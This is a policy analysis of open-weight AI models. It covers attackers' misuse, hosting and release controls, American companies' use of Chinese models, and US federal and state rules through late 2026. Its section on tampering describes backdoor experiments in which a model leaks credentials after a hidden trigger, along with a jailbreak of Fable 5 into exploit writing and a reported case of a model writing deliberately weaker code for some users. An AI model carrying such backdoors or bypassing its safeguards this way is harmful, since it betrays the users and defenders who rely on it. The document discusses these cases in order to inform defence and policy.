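A ban on using certain models would prevent few attacks, because attackers would ignore it. It could protect companies from hidden flaws in the models they run, but it would also take away tools that defenders such as Hugging Face have relied on.

A ban might have an indirect effect by reducing foreign developers' income, which could leave them less money to train new models. Brookings expects bans to backfire and compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home and reduced innovation while Chinese companies came to dominate markets abroad. Trade in cars is only a rough guide to AI, but a domestic ban would likewise leave the same models available in the countries where many attackers live.

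### Controls on hosting sites and services

Sites that distribute the weights, such as Hugging Face, and hosting services that run the models for customers could help limit misuse.

Removing a dangerous model from the main download sites significantly hinders many casual attackers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Determined attackers can still find a copy elsewhere. For removal to work well, sites also have to recognise altered versions of the model, which is difficult when Hugging Face alone lists thousands of them. Sites can't rely on the original licence to identify these versions, because people who upload an altered model don't always keep its restrictions.

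Hosting services can do more against attackers who can't run a large model themselves, because they can close accounts even when the model is already public. But services in different countries would have to cooperate to keep a banned customer from moving between them. They would also have to watch for unusual activity on legitimate accounts, since some attackers use stolen keys.

### Delayed release

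A delay helps only if defenders use the time. Z.ai gave selected security companies access to GLM-5.3 before it offered the model more widely and published the weights. In the earlier patching example, where defenders fix 20 of 1,000 flaws a day, a two-week head start reduces exposure from 25,000 flaw-days to about 13,000. But this assumes that defenders have the model for the whole two weeks and attackers don't. If the developer opens its online service to everyone during the delay, attackers may be able to start before the weights are published.

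Releasing a model in stages could give defenders a longer head start. Thinking Machines suggests beginning with monitored access for vetted defenders, then letting more people use or fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. The company sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so this plan also suits its business. It admits that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

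A competitor can also cut a delay short by publishing an equally capable model. Developers therefore need to coordinate delays, though less than they would for a permanent ban, because each gives up only a few weeks or months.

### Enforcement against attackers

Police and security companies can go after attackers whichever model they use. In the example above, better enforcement could therefore prevent any of the 100 attacks, not just the 40 that use open-weight models. If it prevented only 3 of the 100, it would still prevent more attacks than the one-country restriction.

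To enforce the law, investigators must identify the attackers and be able to reach them. South Korean police managed this in one of the ARTEX cases, but they would have much more trouble with a group working for a foreign government. Investigators can still seize servers, cancel stolen keys and warn victims, but usually only after an attack has begun. Enforcement is therefore poor protection against an attack that could do severe damage within hours.

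### When a model fails and no safeguard will last

Suppose a test finds that an open-weight model could help amateurs break into hospital computer systems, and that attackers could cheaply undo every available safeguard. The regulator would then have to stop the release, at least for a time, or accept the risk, because a warning label or a filter supplied with the weights would not be enough.

Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of a model whose risk is unacceptable. For a less dangerous model, they suggest alternatives such as running it on the developer's servers or giving the weights to approved users, though those users might leak them. The developer could also try to train a version without the dangerous ability, but that version would have to pass the same worst-case test.

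If a developer published the model anyway and someone used it in a large attack, a court might have to decide whether the developer had been negligent. Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent for this.

How much a suspension achieves depends on what else is available. If the model is well ahead of every other open-weight model, holding it back could deny attackers new capabilities for months. If an equivalent is already public, or a foreign developer publishes one the following week, the suspension prevents few attacks and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. A regulator would have to review its decision regularly, and might reasonably allow the release once the model adds little to what is already public or defenders have fixed most of the flaws it can find.

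## What do businesses and researchers gain from open weights, and what risks do they take on?

Open-weight models give businesses lower prices and more control, and they let researchers study how the models work. But users must do security work that a closed model's developer would do for them, and they may not notice if a model contains a backdoor. Checking who made a model and whether anyone has altered it would address many of these risks at a lower cost than a ban. These checks can't protect users from the original developer, which is the best reason for stricter rules in sensitive systems.

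### Three companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, the committees gathered documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report calls these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive" and does not allege that any of the three companies broke the law.

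Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026).

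DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, because both downloaded the weights for free.

Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its coding model, Composer 2. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It may also have commercial reasons, since SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Anysphere in August.

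All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, according to *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026), an article on the national security site Lawfare. Airbnb said closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility".

### How much cheaper are open-weight models?

American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers use both through an API, according to figures Uren cites from the committees. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) put the maximum at 50 times in July. The saving on a finished task may be smaller. A model that costs a thirtieth as much per token but needs three times as many tokens does the job for a tenth of the price, and the saving shrinks further if an employee has to correct its mistakes.

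The committees did not estimate the cost of self-hosting, which can be high for a company that uses a model only occasionally. Suppose a company can rent suitable machines for $20,000 a month, and a closed model costs $10 per million tokens. Self-hosting is then cheaper above 2 billion tokens a month. But if a hosting company offers the same open-weight model for a thirtieth of the closed model's price, self-hosting saves money only above 60 billion tokens a month, assuming the rented machines can process that many. Staff costs would raise both figures. A smaller company would therefore usually need another reason to self-host, such as privacy.

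Hosting companies can offer low prices partly because they compete to run the same model, and customers can switch hosts without changing models. By about the start of December, more than 40 hosts offered a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* put the price at about $0.0094 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens.

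How much a restriction would cost users depends on what they could use instead. A ban on Chinese models would leave American open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines, although Uren considers these worse. Companies that had fine-tuned a Chinese model would also have to repeat that work on a replacement. A limit on future releases would let companies keep the models they already have. The 30-fold price difference therefore probably overstates the cost of either rule for most users.

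### What researchers can do with the weights

A researcher who uses a closed model can usually see only its inputs and outputs. With the weights, the researcher can also record the model's internal activity while it answers a question, then change part of that activity and see whether the answer changes. This helps show whether a particular pattern inside the model causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. Researchers also need the weights to test how easily an attacker could train away a model's refusals.

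Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat, because a university that has downloaded a model can run the same version years later. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of Codex, a closed programming model, only a few days' notice that it would withdraw the model, although many published studies relied on it. OpenAI then kept access open for researchers, but they still depended on the company's decision.

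Researchers and companies also save money by building on one another's models instead of training their own, as Just Security points out.

A rule that blocked the open release of only the most capable new models would still allow most of this research. But researchers could not be sure that their findings from older models applied to the newest ones. Developers could let vetted researchers study those models privately, as NTIA suggested in 2024, but the developers would then decide who could examine their products.

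### How widely do American companies use Chinese models?

About 60% of the tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. This is a poor measure of the whole market, for several reasons:

- OpenRouter can't see models that companies run on their own machines. The committees warn that data from routing services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models for this reason.
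- It also misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes closed models look less popular than they are.
- Developers who use a routing service may be unusually keen to compare prices and switch models.
- Tokens are not money. If open-weight models processed 60% of tokens at a thirtieth of the price of closed ones, they would receive only about 5% of the spending.

Chinese models' share of usage also depends on which models are counted in the total. In the week of 7 to 13 September, OpenRouter processed 127 trillion tokens worldwide, including 61.2 trillion for Chinese models and 21.8 trillion for American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models therefore had 48% of all tokens, but 74% of those that went to either Chinese or American models.

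Other measures give different impressions. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found that among those that paid for AI, the share paying for a platform that serves open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. An earlier study by MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese open models had 17% of global downloads and American ones 15.8%, according to Generative AI Newsletter's *MIT's 6 Million Question*. But download counts don't measure how much a model is used, since a single copy might serve millions of customers or never run.

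The three case studies can't show how widely American businesses use Chinese models, because the committees picked companies that were already using them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that many claims about China's lead in AI rest on treating "examples as the whole landscape". There is good evidence that Chinese models are common in American business, but nobody has a reliable figure for their share.

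### Could American companies become dependent?

The committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees fear that models will be even harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Anysphere, for example, released Composer 2 before disclosing that it was built on a Kimi model.

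However, Alibaba can't switch off the copy of Qwen that Airbnb already uses. Airbnb depends on Alibaba only for new versions, and its access to those is uncertain. The committees say that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Alibaba has not released the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

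DoorDash estimated that it could need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. If the developer stopped publishing new versions, DoorDash could keep using the old one during those six months. An American ban that took effect immediately would not allow this, so it could disrupt DoorDash more suddenly than an end to Chinese updates.

Dependence could also spread through other products. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) argues that Chinese companies give away weights to sell the technology around them. This is a bigger concern for a customer of Alibaba's cloud than for a company that runs Qwen on American servers. According to a summary on longform.social, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that wide adoption of open models helps China collect valuable industrial data. But a company that keeps its data on its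 own machines contributes little to that collection.

### Tampered files and hidden backdoors

The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in harmful ways that ordinary security tests miss. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system could have problems that are hard to detect. He has a point, but researchers have shown in experiments how such problems could arise.

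The security company ProjectDiscovery trained a backdoor into a small Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. When run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the altered model handed over a project's credentials after encountering a hidden trigger. The researchers said that "almost nothing you run today would notice", according to Help Net Security.

Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe created a different backdoor, BadEngram, which targets a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned in training. In one controlled experiment, they planted a lasting backdoor by changing only about 0.02% of the model's parameters. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to the memory of a newer Qwen model.

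A backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's is hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally until a request contains the trigger. If one in every million requests contained it, a company that tried 10,000 random requests would have about a 1% chance of including it, and an attacker could choose a much rarer trigger.

The researchers in these experiments altered the models themselves, so the results show what someone could do to a model, not that a Chinese developer has done it. But there is some evidence of harmful behaviour in an unaltered Chinese model. In April testimony, Lohn (2026) cited a CrowdStrike report that DeepSeek's model wrote more vulnerable code when users told it that it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. This might be deliberate or a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

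Attackers can target a model's users without changing the model's behaviour. F5 Labs, a security company's research team, warned that developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run hidden code as soon as someone opens the file. Attackers have used such files to deliver malware. F5 Labs added that American and French open-weight models have security limitations too.

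### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that use open-weight models. It covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. On tampering, they advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking that a file is genuine before testing what the model does.

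A developer can sign a model file cryptographically so that users can check whether anyone has changed it. The signature no longer matches if even one weight changes, so the check would catch a backdoor that affected only 0.02% of the parameters. But it can't reveal a backdoor the developer added before signing. It also can't verify a version that someone else has altered, unless that person signs it and the user has reason to trust them. This is a big gap, since developers have made more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone, according to longform.social.

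The guidance also warns that companies can accidentally weaken a model's built-in safeguards when they fine-tune it, merge it with another model or compress it to save memory. This can happen without making the model noticeably worse at its job, so a company that checks only whether its support assistant still answers customers correctly may miss the weakened safeguards. A company that hosts its own model also has to watch for warnings about new problems and respond to them itself.

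DoorDash seems to take many of these risks seriously. It told the committees that it checks model files for changes, allows only secure file formats, and treats everything a model produces or proposes to do as untrusted. The last precaution helps even if a backdoor goes undetected, because a model can't leak a company's passwords without access to them. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, predicts in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money.

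### Would a ban on Chinese models protect their users?

A ban would help with only some of these problems.

| Risk to the user | What could reduce it | What a ban on Chinese models would do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a model after release | Signatures and trusted download sites | Little, since people can alter American models too |
| A model file runs hidden code | Safer file formats | Little, for the same reason |
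| The original developer hides a backdoor | Tight limits on what the model can access, and independent testing | Help, if users switch to a more trustworthy developer |
| No provider filters or monitors the model | The company's own controls, or a host that supplies them | Nothing, unless users switch to a model with these controls |
| The developer stops publishing new versions | A replacement that the company has already tested | Force users to switch sooner |

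A ban is most useful when the developer is malicious, which is also when provenance checks fail. A ban therefore makes more sense for a computer that controls a power station than for an assistant that answers holiday booking questions. A power company might accept a more expensive model to avoid even a small chance of a backdoor.

The committees make a similar distinction. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also stop organisations from buying the models with federal cybersecurity grants. None of these measures would by itself stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer support. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a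 list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the start.

The think tank CNAS (2026) also argues that the United States should address the risks of Chinese models without banning them. It wants both better evidence about those risks and direct action to weaken China's AI developers, and it considers the latter the most durable way to reduce the risks. Its report *Red Lines* recommends classified testing of advanced Chinese systems and security standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Such testing could help answer Uren's criticism, because a confirmed backdoor in one widely used Chinese model would be much stronger evidence than a general warning.

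The committees' most ambitious proposal is a national programme to build American open-weight models. The government would provide computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would buy the resulting models. American developers would also get "lawful access" to frontier models for training, a legal form of distillation. Uren supports the programme but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to object to that access.

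A good American open-weight model would give companies a reason to leave Chinese ones voluntarily. It would also make a later ban less disruptive, since companies would have an alternative. There is already some demand for American models: Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among OpenRouter's ten most used models around the start of December, although Nvidia was offering it for free. But American models would need signatures, safe file formats and monitoring just as much as Chinese ones, and attackers could download them too.

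### Do closed models concentrate power?

Supporters of open weights argue that without them a few companies would control a technology that everyone else needs. Those companies could raise prices, refuse certain customers or decide which topics their models cover. The start-up investor Andreessen Horowitz says that open source reduces market concentration by making it easier to start a company. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, even the committees' chairmen accepted in a July letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer an alternative to a few closed providers.

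However, closed suppliers also compete with one another. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's prices can go to OpenAI or Google. The price of Anthropic's Mythos models fell sharply during 2026. Cheap open-weight models may have contributed, but so may rival closed models and lower running costs.

Using more than one closed supplier also protects customers from outages. A supplier that is unavailable 1% of the time is down for more than three and a half days a year. Two such suppliers that fail independently would both be down for less than an hour a year on average. But suppliers may share a cloud provider, or a government order may affect several at once. They may also have similar rules about what their models can do, so if one refuses a customer's request, the others may too. Hugging Face ran into this problem when it investigated its July break-in. In these cases, a model on a company's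 own machines is a better backup, even if it is less capable.

Open weights can create single points of failure of their own. If Alibaba accidentally trained a security flaw into a Qwen model, thousands of models derived from it might inherit the flaw, and Alibaba could not correct them all. Use can also become concentrated in one model. DonanımHaber reported that by around the start of December, one DeepSeek model was processing more tokens on OpenRouter than the next nine models combined.

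Still, DeepSeek has less power over those customers than a closed developer would, because dozens of companies can host the same model and customers can keep a copy. This advantage lasts only as long as the copy is good enough for the job. Training a better model costs far more than running an old one, so even with open weights, most businesses depend on a few developers for new models. A testing rule that occasionally delayed a release would barely increase that dependence, but a permanent limit on capable open-weight models could leave businesses with only closed suppliers for their most demanding work.

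## What has the United States done about open-weight models?

As of 2 December 2026, no federal law stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. The government took its strongest action of the year in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models for almost three weeks. In August it set up voluntary tests for the most capable closed models but not for open-weight ones. Officials also threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but they had imposed neither measure by mid-November.

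These measures vary widely in legal force. Some are laws, while others are ideas that anonymous sources described to reporters.

| Date | Measure | Status | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Ban on DeepSeek's AI in Pentagon systems | Law | Limits military use |
| January 2026 | California's frontier AI act | Law, in force | Large developers must publish safety information |
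| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Order creating a voluntary scheme | No distinction between open and closed models |
| 12 June 2026 | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order, lifted 30 June | None, since both models were closed |
| July 2026 | Sanctions over distillation | Threat by officials | None so far |
| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Would cover some hosts, but not a company that only publishes weights |
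| 4 August 2026 | Testing framework | Voluntary scheme, described in press reports | Leaves open-weight models out |
| September 2026 | Power to block unsafe models | Senate draft, described in press reports | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Disclosure of Chinese models | Idea, described in press reports | Would affect businesses that use them |
| November 2026 | Ban on Chinese models for agencies and contractors | Proposal by two House chairmen | Would limit government use |
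| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Law, not yet in force | Similar to California's |

### Policy before 2026

In its July 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence about the most capable models, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and keep the ability to act.

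California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a month later. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage, and be able to shut their models down. In the final version, the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company could still have published its weights. But the duty of care extended to copies that other people had cheaply fine-tuned, and supporters of open models feared this would discourage releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

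In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, so the controls would have loosened as open-weight models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

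Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open weights. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, promised to help start-ups and universities get computing power, and argued that American open models could become a global standard. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

### The executive order of 2 June

Less than a year later, the administration was worried enough about hacking to want to see models before their release. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It sets out a process in four steps:

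1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

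An open-weight model could meet this definition, which depends only on hacking ability. However, the order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of a model, a phrase that would cover posting weights online.

An earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the White House postponed the signing because companies were worried about overregulation. In the earlier patching example, defenders needed 50 days to fix every flaw, so the difference between 30 and 90 days could matter a lot. But the order gives the 30 days to the government, so they would help hospitals and banks only if officials passed on what they found. The order provides for this through a clearinghouse where agencies and companies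 would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, regardless of which model they used.

### How the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a mandatory directive to stop every foreign national from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

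Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law allows this because it can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationalities, so it switched both products off for everyone.

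Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* gives a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

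Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said less capable models could find the same flaws. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that one of these models was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. If this is right, the government took a closed model off the market for something a freely available one could also do. But Anthropic had a reason to play down the problem, and officials may have worried more about what else the jailbreak could unlock than about these particular flaws.

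The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Under pressure, the company had also accepted much of what the executive order described as voluntary. It promised to give the government access to models before release and to share information about jailbreaks and misuse, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

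In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. OpenAI responded by agreeing to let the government approve every customer for its next model, GPT-5.6, Dawn reported.

The same approach would not have worked on Kimi K2.7, because Moonshot could not recall the published weights. US export rules also generally exclude published software and technology.

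### The testing framework of 4 August

On 4 August, the White House told leading AI companies how the voluntary tests would work. It has not published the framework, so everything known about it comes from people who spoke to reporters. They described the exemption in slightly different ways:

- Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American media, says the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and leaves out American open-weight models.
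- The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story, says officials told the companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing.
- CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says open models are exempt "at least for now".

These accounts are compatible and together suggest that no open-weight model is covered, wherever it comes from. Xinhua adds that the government might review open-weight models later if their capabilities improve sharply.

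The companies may also disagree with the White House about which closed models are advanced enough to count, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Xinhua. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably qualify. Participation is voluntary, but some industry representatives thought releasing a model without a review would be risky, which is understandable given that the government had recently forced two models offline.

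Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible scheme at a conference in Las Vegas. He said a formal regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "be obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. He also said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions.

The government still tests some open-weight models despite the exemption. CAISI has tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and it doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. But the government loses the chance to test before release, which matters more for a model that its developer can't recall.

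So far, exempting American open-weight models has probably done little harm, since the most capable open-weight models are Chinese and their developers might not have volunteered anyway. The exemption would do more harm if an American company trained an open-weight model close to the frontier.

### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

The administration separately complained that Chinese developers copied American models. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused China of stealing American companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The State Department then raised the issue with foreign governments, according to a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

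That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on specific Chinese models to a general one. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban.

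Reuters reported that by mid-November the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. The government may have wanted to avoid a dispute with China, since Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington less than two months after the August announcement. No official has given this as the reason.

Sanctions might do little to stop Americans from using Chinese models. They could prevent a company from paying Moonshot, but Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they used. To have a large effect, sanctions would also have to ban people from using or hosting the free weights.

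### Bills in Congress

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). The full text, by Lieu (2026), in *AI Kill Switch Act*, covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.
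- It offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

A company that only publishes weights would not meet the second condition. A cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model could meet all three. But it would only have to be able to shut down its own service, so copies on other machines would keep running.

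This could change after the bill became law. The secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available. The secretary might exempt open-weight developers more clearly, or include them. Including them could amount to a ban on publishing the most expensive models, because no developer can shut down copies on other people's machines.

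The secretary could order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as a model acting in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company at the minimum revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine would equal a year's income from the model after 25 days.

The bill is aimed mainly at closed models that escape their developers' control. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, posted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress had to pass the bill that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

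Senators discussed a stronger measure in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the developer could challenge the decision in court. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and nobody had published the text.

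A power to block releases would work much better for open-weight models than a kill switch, because the government could use it while the developer still has the only copy. It's unclear whether the senators intend the power to cover open-weight models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such advanced models. Even if the final law covered open weights, it could not easily stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model in China. Cruz has said the talks concern biological and nuclear threats, so the senators may not treat hacking as a reason to block a model.

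### What California and New York require

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and the states have so far imposed more binding duties on developers than Congress has. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Any of them with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

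Open-weight developers have the same duties under SB 53 as closed-weight developers. The law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing weights. Developers don't have to pass a test or keep the ability to shut the model down, but they must explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

The duty to report incidents is less effective for open-weight models, because their developers can't see what people do with them and may learn of an incident from the news. SB 53 also covers only some cyberattacks. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The Vapor Panda campaign might not count, however much damage it did, because a person gave the agents instructions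 at decision points.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped some open-weight releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with rules like California's. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The amended act does not require developers to keep their weights private.

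### Procurement bans and the disclosure proposal

Governments have found it easier to restrict what their own staff use. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025. That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. A rule that names one company is simple to write, but it doesn't cover other Chinese developers and may miss a DeepSeek model that someone has fine-tuned and renamed.

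The federal government had not imposed a general ban by November 2026. According to the Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. In November, the chairmen of the two House committees that had investigated Airbnb urged the administration to introduce a ban that would also cover contractors.

In mid-November, three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would make American companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use of the models without a ban that might anger companies or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or whether officials would turn it into a formal rule.

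Disclosure would give customers useful information, especially when a company has built its product on another company's model, but a notice that says only "Chinese" would not show whether the model runs on American servers or whether anyone has checked it for tampering. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep its data separate. A customer might reasonably worry less about that arrangement than about an app that sends conversations to China, but both companies might have to post the same notice.

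### Why closed models faced limits and open ones did not

The June directive and the August framework left the tightest controls on the models that were easiest to control. This was partly because the Commerce Department could send Anthropic a letter and expect the models to be offline that night, whereas no company could have withdrawn a model whose weights were already published.

The government also had weaker security reasons to test open-weight models first. The framework is meant for the most capable models, and the best open-weight models were several months behind the best closed ones at hacking. But with a lag of only months, an open-weight model may soon match a closed model that was tested, and the open-weight model's developer would not have to submit it for testing.

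The remaining reasons are political and economic. Officials want American companies to compete with China's open-weight developers, and tests could slow the American companies down. On 24 November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy" was strong support for open-weight models, according to HeadTopics. This support has been somewhat inconsistent. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the national security technology strategy of August 2026 leaves open-weight AI off its list of 12 areas of AI that the United States intends to lead. The strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete.

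Critics object that limiting only closed models can push people towards models with weaker safeguards. Haitham Mengad, whose music start-up lost access to Fable 5, told Dawn that the episode was a "powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Dawn also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The directive can't explain most of that fall, because it came only in mid-June. Open models had also been improving while closed ones became more expensive.

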